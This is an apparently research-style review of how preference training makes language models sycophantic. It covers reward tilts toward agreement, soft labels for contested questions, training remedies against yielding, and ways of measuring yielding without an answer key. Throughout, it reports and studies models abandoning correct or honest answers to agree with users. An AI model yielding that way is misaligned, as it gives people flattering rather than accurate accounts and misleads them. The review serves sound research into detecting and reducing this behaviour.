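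Fang and colleagues got better replies when they subtracted part of the spread from the average score, which penalizes replies that the model predicts will divide raters. On a contested question, the penalty would favor a vague reply over one that stands by "offensive" if the vague reply divides raters less. They did not test for that, and neither study measured whether the resulting language models yielded more to users.

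### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the next step, in which the language model learns from the scores. They start from a standard result about training that raises reward while keeping the model close to the base model it started from. The best possible model under such training multiplies the base model's probability for each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is the optimization strength, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger β lets the model move further from the base model.

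Let A be 1 for a reply that endorses the user's view and 0 for one that does not. The covariance theorem then gives the change in how often the model agrees:

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the base model's replies, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over them. Agreement rises exactly when agreeing replies tend to have larger weights than the rest. If p is the base model's chance of agreeing with the user, the same change can be written as

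change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting replies. When β is small, the direction depends only on the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing replies minus the average reward of correcting ones.

Take a reward of 1 for agreement, 0 for correction, and an optimization strength of 1. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e, or about 2.72:

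| Chance of agreeing before | Chance of agreeing after | Change in percentage points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 | 1 |
| 95% | 98% | 3 | 1 |

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50 percent, so the same reward has the greatest visible effect where the base model is undecided. This connects the two routes from disputed labels to yielding, because a model with weak judgments on contested questions would be more affected by any reward for agreement, even if that reward were the same for every question.

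Firm judgments offer limited protection, however, because the log-odds shift by 1 in every row. With an optimization strength of 3, the chance of agreeing would rise from 5 percent to 51 percent. The arithmetic is the same as for lead and push, except that the change from training lasts. Also, p is the chance of agreeing after the user has stated a view, so a model that is sure of its answer when the user states no view may still start near 50 percent.

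When optimization is strong, the gap in mean reward between agreeing replies and corrections may not predict which the model will favor. Suppose every agreeing reply gets a reward of 1, while 90 percent of corrections get 0 and the other 10 percent, which are unusually good, get 3. Corrections then average 0.3. If the model starts out agreeing 50 percent of the time, agreement rises to 55 percent at an optimization strength of 0.5, but falls to 48 percent at a strength of 1 and 15 percent at a strength of 2, because the model increasingly produces the excellent corrections. Whether preference training increases yielding can therefore depend on the best replies of each kind as well as the typical ones.

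### Does a split create a tilt toward the user?

The theorem takes the rewards as given. To relate them to the raters' votes, Shapira and colleagues consider comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry formula can match those votes, the mean reward gap between the two replies equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one.

Disagreement among raters therefore does not by itself make the model more likely to agree with the user. A 50–50 split on such pairs produces no gap, so preference training leaves agreement roughly where it was. If six in ten raters prefer the correction, the gap is −0.41 and training should reduce agreement.

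Disagreement can, however, let a small additional preference decide the result. In the earlier example of ten raters, two who liked a gracious concession were enough to reverse a six-to-four vote for standing by "offensive", which changed the gap from −0.41 to +0.41. With a strength of 1, a model that used to concede half the time would now concede 60 percent of the time. If all ten raters had agreed on the substance, the same two would only have reduced the vote for standing firm to eight to two. The gap would then be −1.39, and the model would concede only 20 percent of the time.

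The second route therefore requires raters to disagree about the substance of the replies but share a preference for replies that agree with the user. The main historical evidence for this preference is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023). According to Shapira and colleagues, it found in existing preference data that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

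Averaging more votes tends to cancel out raters' independent errors, but it does not remove a bias that many raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this point about tired or distressed raters. The paper offers a hypothesis without data, but the same arithmetic applies to a shared preference for replies that agree with the user.

Majority voting can enlarge raters' lean toward the reply that concedes to the user. If raters are evenly divided on the substance, and a shared taste for concession raises each rater's chance of choosing that reply from 50 to 55 percent, the concession wins the majority vote 57 percent of the time with three raters and about 84 percent of the time with 101. On a settled question, the same taste might lower each rater's chance of choosing the reply that stands firm from 95 to 90 percent, but that reply still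 wins 97 percent of three-person votes. Preference collections rarely have more than five raters per pair, so the enlargement should usually be small.

### Raters who favor their own beliefs

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may also reward agreement because they share the user's belief. They conjecture that this effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since that person always shares the belief. If so, models trained on such ratings should be more sycophantic than models trained on other people's ratings.

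For contested questions, the conjecture has a surprising consequence. Suppose raters always vote for their own view, and users hold each view as often as raters do. On a question that divides people 60 to 40, the reply that agrees with the user wins when the user and rater are both in the majority or both in the minority:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent

When people split 95 to 5 on a question, raters prefer the reply that agrees with the user about 90 percent of the time. With independent raters, training therefore rewards agreement least on the most contested questions. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggested, a model would learn that agreement is rewarded mainly from questions on which most users are right. It might then also agree with users on questions where people disagree.

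If users rate their own conversations, the reply that agrees with them wins every time on both kinds of question. Who rates the replies could therefore matter more than how evenly people are divided. Researchers can't detect this difference if a data set records only the winning reply and not whether the rater wrote the prompt.

### How common is the tilt?

Shapira and colleagues measured the mean reward gap in three public reward models, which had about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons. In some prompts, a user asked a factual question, such as whether muscle can turn into fat, and added a belief, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenged a correct answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's view and 64 that corrected it, then compared the average scores the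 reward models gave each group.

The three reward models scored replies that agreed with the user above replies that corrected the user on about 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The share was similar across the models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrections scored higher on the remaining 60 to 70 percent, so the models had not learned a general rule that agreement is good.

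The tilt also predicted the effect of selecting replies by reward. The researchers had another model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, the selected reply endorsed the user's mistake more often on prompts with a tilt toward agreement and less often on the others. This supports the theorem's account of how a tilt affects behavior, though it does not show what caused the tilt.

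Style may explain some of the tilt. The researchers produced the two sets of replies by instructing the model either to support the user's stance or to put accuracy first. The supportive replies may have been warmer or more assertive, and the study did not control for length or tone. Also, in one of the prompt templates the user suggests the correct answer, so a higher score for agreement would not be a mistake there.

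These measurements provide little evidence about contested questions. The theorem covers agreement with any view, but almost all the prompts had known answers. In one sample prompt, the user asks for the model's favorite color and says they think the answer is blue, which is a matter of taste but hardly a dispute. The share of prompts with a tilt might be higher on questions that divide people, because raters have no shared correct answer to weigh against a pleasant reply, or lower, because replies on both sides can be well argued. The study did not compare prompts by how much the reward models' own raters had disagreed, which would be necessary to test the second route.

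Reward models also reflect raters' votes least reliably on divided pairs. If a reward model does not match the votes exactly, Shapira and colleagues can guarantee that it rewards agreement more only when raters' preference for agreement is large enough to outweigh the error. If all the probabilities lie between 10 and 90 percent and the model is off by five points on average, raters would have to favor agreement by about 64 to 36. The reward models trained on MultiPref gave the reply they favored an average probability of 80 percent on divided pairs, so their errors there were probably much larger than five points. When raters are evenly split, a reward model could just as easily favor standing firm as conceding.

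### A penalty for agreement

Since a reward gap raises agreement, subtracting the right amount from the reward of agreeing replies should cancel the rise. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that does this. In the notation above, the penalty is

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀))

In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, the penalty is 1, so both kinds of reply have a reward of 0 and agreement stays at 5 or 50 percent. When corrections already have the larger average weight, the penalty is zero, so training can still reduce agreement. The penalty does not reduce yielding that the base model already had. This is a serious limit because most of the models in stage-by-stage studies yielded before preference training began.

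The researchers did not train a model with this penalty. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward made the highest-scoring of several replies less sycophantic. Any such method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and strong optimization may produce replies that agree with the user without triggering the detector.

The penalty has a more basic problem on contested questions, because it applies only to prompts in which the user's view is false. For the forum comment, somebody would first have to decide that a user who calls it harmless is wrong, even though four in ten annotators also called it harmless. If the penalty applied to every stated view instead, it would also discourage the model from agreeing with a user who calls the comment offensive.

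## Would training on recorded disagreement make a model yield less?

Training on soft labels could make a model more or less likely to yield to a user, depending on whether it reports the share of annotators who chose a label or gives a single answer, and on how strongly a user's statement influences it.

### A share or a verdict

Suppose a model has learned that six in ten people find a forum comment offensive, and tells the user so. The user replies, "I don't think it is." The model can repeat the figure, because it gave no verdict of its own and the objection doesn't contradict the figure. The user is probably among the four in ten who don't find the comment offensive.

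The share of people who hold a view also has a correct value, even when the question they disagree on has no correct answer. If a model gives that share as 60 percent before a user objects and 45 percent afterward, researchers can check both figures against a survey. A model that learned from ten votes should give only a rough figure, because six votes out of ten are compatible with anything from about 30 to 80 percent of the public.

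*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) recommends soft labels as the default for subjective tasks. On three data sets of images and text, soft labels brought models' probabilities 32 percent closer to the annotators' votes on average, without reducing accuracy. Models were also much more likely to be uncertain where annotators disagreed. These results support the first half of the argument, that a model can learn how annotators were divided, but they don't show that it will still report that division when a user objects.

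The argument against soft labels applies when the model has to choose between "offensive" and "not offensive". A 60/40 target gives its answer a lead of only 0.4, compared with 1.6 for majority labels from ten annotators in the earlier example. Soft labels therefore change the outcome only for pushes between 0.4 and 1.6, which reverse the answer of a model trained on soft labels but not of one trained on majority labels. Many real pushes are larger than 1.6, and no realistic label would have protected against the repeated assertions that overturned even near-certain answers.

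The comparison also changes if the model samples its answer instead of always giving the likelier one. A push of 1 lowers the chance of "offensive" by 24 points with soft labels (from 60 to 36 percent) and by 19 points with majority labels (from 83 to 64 percent), a modest difference. Without a control like Huang and Zhang's, a test would also count some of the soft-label model's ordinary variation as yielding.

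Neither argument covers how a model responds when a user disagrees with it. Soft labels describe how people judge a comment, but they give no examples of how to treat that user. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) notes that a model can match a population's views overall and still shift toward whatever each user has said. In the extreme case, 60 percent of users call the comment offensive, 40 percent call it harmless, and the model agrees with all of them. It says "offensive" in 60 percent of conversations, which matches the votes, but it yields every time. Real models partly behave this way. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a finding from the ELEPHANT benchmark that in 48 percent of cases, models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took.

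A model that estimates what share of people would mind something can still yield to a user by changing its estimate. Most of Wang and Koch's models moved partway toward nearby positions on a scale. Similarly, a user who says "hardly anyone would mind that" might bring a model's estimate down from 60 percent to 45.

Training on answers that no user has challenged may even increase yielding. *Pressure, What Pressure?* fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on such answers as the first step of a longer method. After this step, the model kept its stance on opinion questions less often when a user claimed to be a Nobel laureate or a similar authority, in 74.1 percent of replies compared with 88.7 percent before. The training answers took clear positions, so the result may not carry over to soft labels, but it is a reason to doubt that training on data without pushback would leave yielding unchanged.

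### The closest experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on soft labels or individual annotators' votes and then measured whether it yields to users. The closest is *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on survey answers to contested questions and tested them for several kinds of sycophancy.

The answers came from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, which records each respondent's politics, gender, education, income and marital status. Zhao and colleagues used these details to define 13 groups, such as Democrats and people with low incomes. A language model rewrote each survey question as a chat message and wrote replies, each arguing for one option. The researchers discarded any reply that hedged or refused. For each group, they paired a reply defending its most common answer with a reply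 defending another answer, and trained the model to prefer the first. They left out questions on which all the groups being compared had the same most common answer.

They did this with four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using either supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies or DPO on the pairs. The training shifted the models toward their groups' answers. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, DPO raised how often a model chose its own group's answer from 29.1 to 40.6 percent.

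The sycophancy tests included 1,000 factual questions, each followed by "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Other tests measured whether a user's stated belief lowered accuracy, and whether a model comforted people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. Training raised these measures for some groups and lowered them for others, so the averages changed little. DPO matched the group's opinions better than supervised fine-tuning did, and caused smaller shifts in clearly harmful directions.

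Yielding did not rise consistently, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that training on contested questions always teaches models to yield. However, the training replies all argued for a position without hedging, which may have taught the models to stand firm and hidden an effect of the disputed subject matter. The study also had no comparison models trained on undisputed questions, and the "Are you sure?" test covered only factual questions.

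The experiment can't show whether soft labels help either, because the training data left out disagreement within each group. A question that split Democrats 51 to 49 produced the same kind of pair as one that split them 95 to 5. The survey contains every respondent's answer, so researchers could repeat the experiment using the share of each group that chose each answer as the target. They would need to test the trained models separately on giving a verdict and on estimating a share, since soft labels might help with one and hurt with the other.

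### Training a model to keep its answer

Other methods keep the labels unchanged and train the model directly against yielding. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one. It turns labels from 17 public data sets into claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. An invented professor agrees or disagrees with the claim, but the correct reply depends only on the label.

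After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, Google's Flan-PaLM models repeated the user's view 4.7 to 10.0 percent less often on questions about politics, philosophy and language research that have no correct answer. The training data contained no questions of that kind, so the effect generalized. The larger models also stopped agreeing with users who endorsed absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. After the same training, the smallest model agreed with every wrong sum, whether or not the user had given a view.

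The method treats every label as true, but annotators often disagree about the sentiment of film reviews, so it may teach a model to dismiss a user's reasonable minority view. Wei and colleagues probably reduced this problem by removing claims that the model judged incorrectly when no user had given an opinion. They reasoned that a model can't learn to separate the truth from the user's view if it can't judge the claim correctly on its own. A model's answer is presumably more likely to differ from a label that people also dispute, so this filter should have removed many contested items. The study did not test whether the models still agreed with users who were right.

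In *Sycophancy under Pressure*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) present Pressure-Tune, a method that fine-tunes a model on 11,190 dialogues about school science questions. In each dialogue, the assistant gives the right answer and the user insists on a wrong one. The target reply explains why the user's option is wrong and repeats the right answer. A stronger model, given the correct answers, wrote these explanations.

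Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B replaced 92 percent of its correct answers with the user's wrong suggestion. Afterward it replaced 12 percent, though its accuracy on the original questions fell from 80.3 to 76.8 percent. For Qwen3 4B, the rate fell from 45 to 1 percent with no loss of accuracy.

The user is wrong in every training dialogue and every test. Even when the model's first answer is wrong, the user suggests a different wrong answer. A model that never changed its answer would therefore get a perfect score. The paper concludes that its models still respond to valid feedback, but no user in its tests offers any. Applying Pressure-Tune to the forum comment would also require choosing a correct answer. If developers chose the majority label, they would train the model to tell the four in ten people who disagree that they are mistaken.

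*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) directly tested four small open models for this kind of stubbornness, using four sets of questions with known answers. When a model was right, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. A good model should keep its answer here. When a model was wrong, the user supplied a note with evidence for the right answer, which should lead a good model to change its answer.

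The researchers used DPO to train each model to keep correct answers under pressure. For three of the models, yielding fell in all 12 combinations of question set and model, but in nine of the 12 the models also accepted at least one form of evidence less often. Some of these drops were tiny. The largest was on a fact-checking set, where Llama 3.1 8B yielded 32.9 percentage points less often but corrected its mistakes 53.7 points less often when given a reference note. When the user presented the same evidence as a personal belief, corrections fell by 48.9 points.

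Training made the fourth model, Qwen3 8B, yield more on all four sets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. Before training, it had yielded on only 17.1 percent of its correct answers, averaged over the sets. A method that reduces yielding in a very compliant model can evidently increase it in one that already yielded fairly little.

After training on both kinds of conversation together, Llama 3.1 8B yielded 26.4 points less often on the fact-checking set without becoming less responsive to evidence. But the joint training reduced yielding and improved at least one measure of correction in only 10 of the 16 combinations. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is difficult because the parts of the network that drive the two behaviors overlap substantially. Supervised fine-tuning, the approach that Wei and colleagues and Pressure-Tune use, produced the same trade-off.

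### A reward that needs no answer key

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses no answer key. It adapts the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec published in 2004 for surveys on subjective matters. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the rule rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted.

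In this version, 64 replies from one model take the place of the survey respondents. Each sees a true-or-false question along with a user's opinion, answers it, and estimates what percentage of people would say "true". The reward for each reply is

reward = ln(share of replies giving this answer / predicted share) − prediction error

The predicted share is the geometric mean of the 64 predictions. The prediction error is the KL divergence between the actual split of the replies and the split the reply predicted, so it is zero when the two match.

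Suppose 60 percent of the replies say "true", and every reply predicted 50 percent. The first term is ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, for "true" and ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.22, for "false". The prediction error is 0.02 for every reply, and subtracting it gives rewards of 0.16 and −0.24. Training then makes replies with above-average rewards more likely.

The rule favors honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. People who hold a view tend to expect more agreement with it than other people do, so honest answers are, on average, more common than predicted. A reply that copies the user reveals nothing about the model's own belief. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that copying scores lower on average than answering honestly in a very large group, provided the replies behave like those of independent survey respondents who start from the same belief.

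In a test of the method on SmolLM3 3B, the share of answers that changed when the user's opinion was present fell from 23 to 4 percent. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80 to 93 percent, and accuracy without it fell by 2 points. The test used only 100 questions and ran each configuration once.

The improvement did not carry over reliably to other models. On the same questions, flips rose by 1 to 3 points in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, changes small enough to be chance. Flips fell by 9 points in Phi-3 mini, but the researchers had to use the answer key to pick a version saved before the model began giving the same answer regardless of the user. In five-turn conversations, all five models held out longer on average, though the gain was statistically clear in only three.

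Simpler training worked at least as well where labels exist. Wei and colleagues' method reduced SmolLM3's flips to 1 percent with about one eightieth of the computation.

The theory also doesn't explain why rewarding only accurate predictions reduced flips by 14 points, since that part of the reward doesn't depend on which answer the reply gives. Rewarding only surprisingly common answers made the model collapse onto a single answer. Much of the reduction in flips may therefore come from something other than the proven advantage of honesty.

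The true-or-false questions all had correct answers. Some of the longer conversations were debates without an answer key, but they were scored only on how long the model kept its first answer. No test included a user with new evidence, so the effect on a model that has good reason to change its answer is unknown. The reward favors whatever the model already believes, so it would also preserve a mistaken belief.

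### Rewarding rarer answers when opinion is divided

Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the method works because it gives rarer answers an extra reward. They compared it with Peer Truth Serum, which rewards a reply for matching another reply, and rewards it more if the shared answer has been rare. Peer Truth Serum reduced flips by 15 points. Two versions of another rule, which reward agreement without a bonus for rarity, did not significantly reduce them. Because the comparison covers only four rules and one data set, the explanation remains a conjecture, as the researchers acknowledge.

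A bonus for rare answers could keep a model from abandoning the minority answer to a contested question. Suppose 60 percent of replies call the forum comment offensive and 40 percent call it harmless, and Peer Truth Serum's record of past answers has the same split. An answer of "offensive" matches another reply 60 percent of the time and earns a reward of 1/0.6, or about 1.67 units, when it does. An answer of "harmless" matches 40 percent of the time and earns 1/0.4, or 2.5 units. Both answers earn 1 unit on average, so the model has no incentive to favor either. A reward for giving the majority answer would push the model toward calling the comment offensive every time.

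The Bayesian Truth Serum also favors neither answer if the predictions match the replies, because neither answer is then more common than predicted. In a group of 64, the observed share would still typically differ from 60 percent by about 6 points, and the reward would favor whichever answer was more common than predicted by chance. Over many groups, these random effects should largely cancel.

But suppose a user objects that the comment is harmless, and the model simply adopts that view in a quarter of its replies. The share of replies saying "offensive" falls from 60 to 45 percent. If the model still predicts, correctly, that 60 percent of people would call the comment offensive, the first term of the reward is ln(0.45/0.6), or −0.29, for "offensive" and ln(0.55/0.4), or 0.32, for "harmless". The reward favors "harmless" because yielding to the user has made that answer more common than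 the model predicted.

Mytsyk and colleagues expect a similar problem early in training. They predicted that yielding would rise until the predictions matched the replies, and four of their five relevant runs showed such a rise. But on a contested question, correcting the prediction creates another problem, because the model must predict what percentage of *people* would give an answer, while the reward compares that prediction with the model's own replies. If the prediction falls to 45 percent, the prediction error disappears, but the model has learned to misreport what people think. If the prediction stays at 60 percent, the reward keeps favoring the user. A model that had learned the human split from soft labels could therefore lose it.

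Asking the model to predict its own replies would separate the two quantities, but the incentive would still be uneven. Mytsyk and colleagues give an example in which the model's honest answers favor the user's view 90 to 10, while its predictions stay near 50–50. Following the user then earns an average reward of 0.59, compared with 0.37 for answering honestly. If the user takes the other side, following earns −1.61. Averaged over the two cases, answering honestly earns 0.88 more than following the user. If honest answers split 60 to 40, the advantage is only 0.04. The training method rescales rewards within each group, so a small advantage can still have an effect, but random variation could more easily obscure it.

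These calculations describe how the reward is designed to work. Nobody appears to have tried the reward on questions where the spread of human opinion is known.

### Separate rewards for pressure and evidence

*Pressure, What Pressure?* uses the answer the model gives without pressure as its reference. For each of 800 questions in mathematics, physics, politics and general opinion, the researchers wrote two short, opposing sets of evidence. One question was whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. The supporting evidence included a Finnish trial in which recipients reported greater wellbeing, and the opposing evidence included an estimate that such schemes reduce the labor supply.

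The model first answered with each set of evidence and no pressure, then answered again after a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate had endorsed basic income. Separate parts of the reward favored staying close to the unpressured answer, agreeing with the answer the evidence had supported, and changing position when the evidence changed. An additional part rewarded correct answers in mathematics and physics. Another penalized noncommittal language and agreement with the user's claim.

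Of these methods, this is the most direct attempt to reduce yielding on contested questions while keeping a model open to evidence. Across seven models, the average share of opinion questions on which the model kept its stance under pressure rose from 94.2 to 96.6 percent. The gain is small partly because the models rarely changed their stance to begin with. In a separate test where the user hinted at a wrong answer, yielding fell by about 16 percentage points in each of five models, for example from 71.5 to 55.0 percent in Llama 3.1 8B.

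The result for "Are you sure?" is harder to interpret because Llama 3.1 8B never yielded to it, even before training. Other studies found that released Llama models gave up many answers after similar challenges, so this test may have been unusually gentle or may have missed some changes of answer.

It is also unclear how well the trained models responded to evidence. Their reported scores for faithfulness to context improved, but the paper gives two incompatible definitions of a high score. It means in one place that replies follow the evidence, and in another that they stay the same when the evidence is reversed.

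The penalty for noncommittal language conflicts with the case for soft labels. The researchers' examples of such language include saying that both positions have validity or that the evidence is mixed. In their data, these statements were usually evasive, because each prompt contained evidence for only one side. For other prompts, "people are divided on this" may be the accurate answer, and the penalty could train a model not to give it. The reference answers have the same bias, since the prompt used to produce them required a position in the first sentence.

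Developers might be able to drop the penalty. When researchers removed it from the training of Llama 3.1 8B, the measured shift under increasing pressure rose only from 0.031 to 0.034, but hedging and agreement with the user's claim increased sharply. Removing the part of training that kept replies close to the unpressured answer raised the shift to 0.155, so resistance to pressure seems to have come mainly from that part. Dropping the penalty would also stop the reward from discouraging some justified agreement, because the penalty applies even when the evidence supports the user.

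### What each remedy changes

None of the studies of training against yielding discussed here measured the lead and the push separately, so the second column of this table describes what each method should change, based on its design.

| Remedy | What it should change | Does it need a correct answer? | Tested for yielding on contested questions? | Tested with valid evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
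| Soft labels, with a one-word verdict | Smaller lead on disputed items | No, but it needs several votes per item | No | No |
| Replies that state how people divide | Form of the answer | No, but it needs enough votes to estimate the split | No | No |
| Synthetic user opinions (Wei and colleagues) | Smaller push | Yes | Yes, with 4.7–10.0 percent less repetition of the user's view | No |
| Pressure-Tune | Smaller push | Yes | No | No |
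| Bayesian Truth Serum | Smaller push, with possible changes to the lead and the predicted split | No | Only for whether the model kept its first answer in debates | No |
| Reward decomposition (*Pressure, What Pressure?*) | Smaller push and less hedging | Only in mathematics and physics | Yes, with a gain of 2.4 points in keeping a stance | Yes, but with inconsistent measures |

The agreement penalty in Papadatos and Freedman's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) should also reduce the push to agree with users. It relies on a classifier trained on a reward model's internal activations for replies already labeled as sycophantic or not, so on contested questions it has the same problem as the penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived.

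Consistency training fits better with replies that report how people disagree. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), a model first answers a question without being told the user's view. It is then trained to give the same answer when the user prefers a wrong one. Because the target is the model's own first answer, it could be "about six in ten people would find this offensive". To adapt the method to contested questions, developers would have to replace the wrong answers with opinions from both sides. They would also need examples in which the answer should change because the user supplies a relevant fact, such as who wrote the comment. Without those, the model might learn to repeat the figure whatever the user told it.

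## How can yielding be told from a reasonable change of mind without an answer key?

Researchers usually measure yielding by counting the correct answers that a model abandons. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), which Yang and colleagues used to compare training stages, grades models' answers to mathematical and medical questions against a reference before and after an objection. It calls a change from right to wrong "regressive" and a change from wrong to right "progressive".

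In SycEval, Fanous and colleagues counted a change of answer as sycophancy whether the new answer was right ("progressive") or wrong ("regressive"). The models changed their answers in 58.2 percent of cases, 43.5 percent progressively and 14.7 percent regressively, so about three quarters of the changes produced a right answer. But a right answer doesn't show that the model had a good reason to change. The strongest of the study's four objections includes an invented citation, and a model that corrects itself because of a fake source is right by luck.

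A contested question has no reference answer, and the majority label is a poor substitute. Suppose the reference for the forum comment is "offensive". If the model says "offensive" and then gives way to a user who says "I don't think it is", the change is regressive. If the model says "harmless" and gives way to a user who says "I think it's offensive", the change is progressive. In both conversations, the model dropped its answer in response to an unsupported assertion. The score also counts agreement with four in ten annotators as an error, and a move to "people are divided on this" would match neither label.

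The reference would also depend on chance. If 60 percent of the public finds a comment offensive, a majority of three randomly chosen raters will still label it "harmless" 35 percent of the time. The same conversation would then change from regressive to progressive because different people happened to label the comment.

Even where a correct answer exists, the count of changes depends on which model grades the replies. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) reran SycEval's strongest objection on 400 of its questions. GPT-4o's grades implied 93 changes between right and wrong, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's grades of the same replies implied 40. Only 29 cases appeared in both counts. The researchers read the 20 of Gemini's 40 cases that their own test had cleared. In nine, the tested model had corrected a mistake, and in the other eleven it had kept a correct position but Gemini had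 misread the new phrasing. A hedged reply about a contested comment would probably be even harder to grade.

### Turns and wording

SycEval also compared objections sent in the same message as the question with objections sent after the model had answered. In mathematics, models changed their answers in 61.75 percent of the first group and 56.52 percent of the second, a difference Fanous and colleagues attributed to timing.

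Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that the two conversations also differ in wording. At the two weakest of the four levels, the one-message version names an answer, while the two-turn version only tells the model it is wrong and asks whether it is sure. They added a two-turn objection that names an answer and tested three small open models in five combinations of model and question format.

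Naming an answer raised the share of replies that followed the user by 14.1 to 48.9 percentage points. When both versions named an answer, the timing result reversed in three of the five comparisons, and models followed the user less when the objection came with the question than when it came later. Both exceptions involved Qwen3 4B. The reversal fits the earlier study of exam questions, in which "I think the answer is B" had much more effect after the model had answered.

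The position of a formatting instruction can also affect how often a model yields. SycEval's objections end with an instruction to give the correct answer concisely. When Gupta and colleagues moved that instruction into the original question, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 42.8 percent of its correct answers instead of 54.7 percent, but Qwen3 4B's overall rate did not change. A single template can therefore make one model look more compliant than another for reasons unrelated to the objection.

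These results come from one benchmark and small models, but they matter for any comparison between contested and settled questions. When a question has only two options, even a bare challenge implies the other answer, so contested and settled questions should have the same number of options.

### Comparing a model with its own probabilities

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, replace the answer key with the model's own probabilities. For a claim X and a piece of evidence E, they ask the model for

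- its prior, the probability of X before it sees the evidence;
- the probability of E if X is true, and the probability of E if X is false;
- its posterior, the probability of X given E.

Bayes' rule gives the posterior that the other three answers imply:

implied posterior = P(E if X) × P(X) / [P(E if X) × P(X) + P(E if not X) × (1 − P(X))]

They then ask for the posterior twice more, once after a named third person has predicted X and once after the user has. The third person is a control, because anyone's opinion may be some evidence. If the posterior moves more for the user than for the third person, the extra movement is harder to justify.

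Take the forum comment, and let X be that it is harmless. Suppose the comment contains a slur, and the evidence is that its writer belongs to the group the slur refers to. The model gives X a prior of 40 percent. It estimates that the writer would belong to the group in 50 percent of harmless cases and 20 percent of offensive ones. The implied posterior is 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or 62.5 percent. The model's stated posteriors might be these:

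| What the prompt adds to the comment | Stated probability of "harmless" | Log-odds | Distance from 62.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | 60% | 0.41 | 2.5 points |
| Evidence, and Emma believes it is harmless | 65% | 0.62 | 2.5 points |
| Evidence, and the user believes it is harmless | 80% | 1.39 | 17.5 points |

Emma's opinion shifts the log-odds by 0.21, about as much as one more vote would justify if the model's prior were based on ten votes. The user's opinion adds another 0.77. An answer key could not have revealed this extra shift, because the evidence favors "harmless" and the model was right to move in that direction.

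Atwell and colleagues used three tasks: predicting how a conversation will end, judging whether an action in a short story is moral, and judging whether behavior is acceptable in a given country. GPT-5.1 wrote the evidence for the first two, and the country was the evidence for the third. They reported results for six models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Claude Haiku 4.5.

All six models moved further toward an opinion when it was the user's. The extra shift ranged from 0.07 log-odds in Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 in Llama 3.2 1B. Those shifts would raise a probability of 60 percent to about 62 and 83 percent, respectively.

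The control also changes which models look sycophantic. Stating the user's opinion, rather than no opinion, moved GPT-4o mini by 0.40 and Phi-4 by 0.29. But most of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurred when the opinion was a third person's. The user's opinion moved it 0.08 further, compared with 0.20 for Phi-4. The control is imperfect because mentioning only one person's view may hint that the user shares it, and because a user may know more than a stranger.

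The second measure is how far the model's stated posterior is from the one Bayes' rule implies. On average, the user's opinion changed this error only slightly, and in some models the error fell. If a model has moved too little in response to the evidence, a user's opinion on the same side as the evidence can bring it closer to the implied posterior by accident. Atwell and colleagues also report that error rose when a model had already moved too far and then moved further toward the user, but this is true by definition because moving further in the same direction increases the distance.

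A more serious difficulty is that the models' probabilities were inconsistent before anyone stated an opinion. The typical error was between 0.20 and 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, far larger than the average change that the user's opinion caused. The total shift also depended on how the researchers asked. For Mistral 7B, it was 0.64 when they asked once and 0.17 when they asked five times with some randomness. For GPT-4o mini, it rose from 0.40 with the first method to 0.56 with the second.

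Consistent probabilities can also be wrong. A model that gives "harmless" a prior of 99 percent for no good reason has no Bayesian error if it updates perfectly from there. On a contested question, the prior could mean either the model's uncertainty or a known split among people. Defining X as "a randomly chosen reader would find this harmless" would remove that ambiguity. Because BASIL puts the opinion in the prompt, it does not test whether a model gives up an answer it has already stated.

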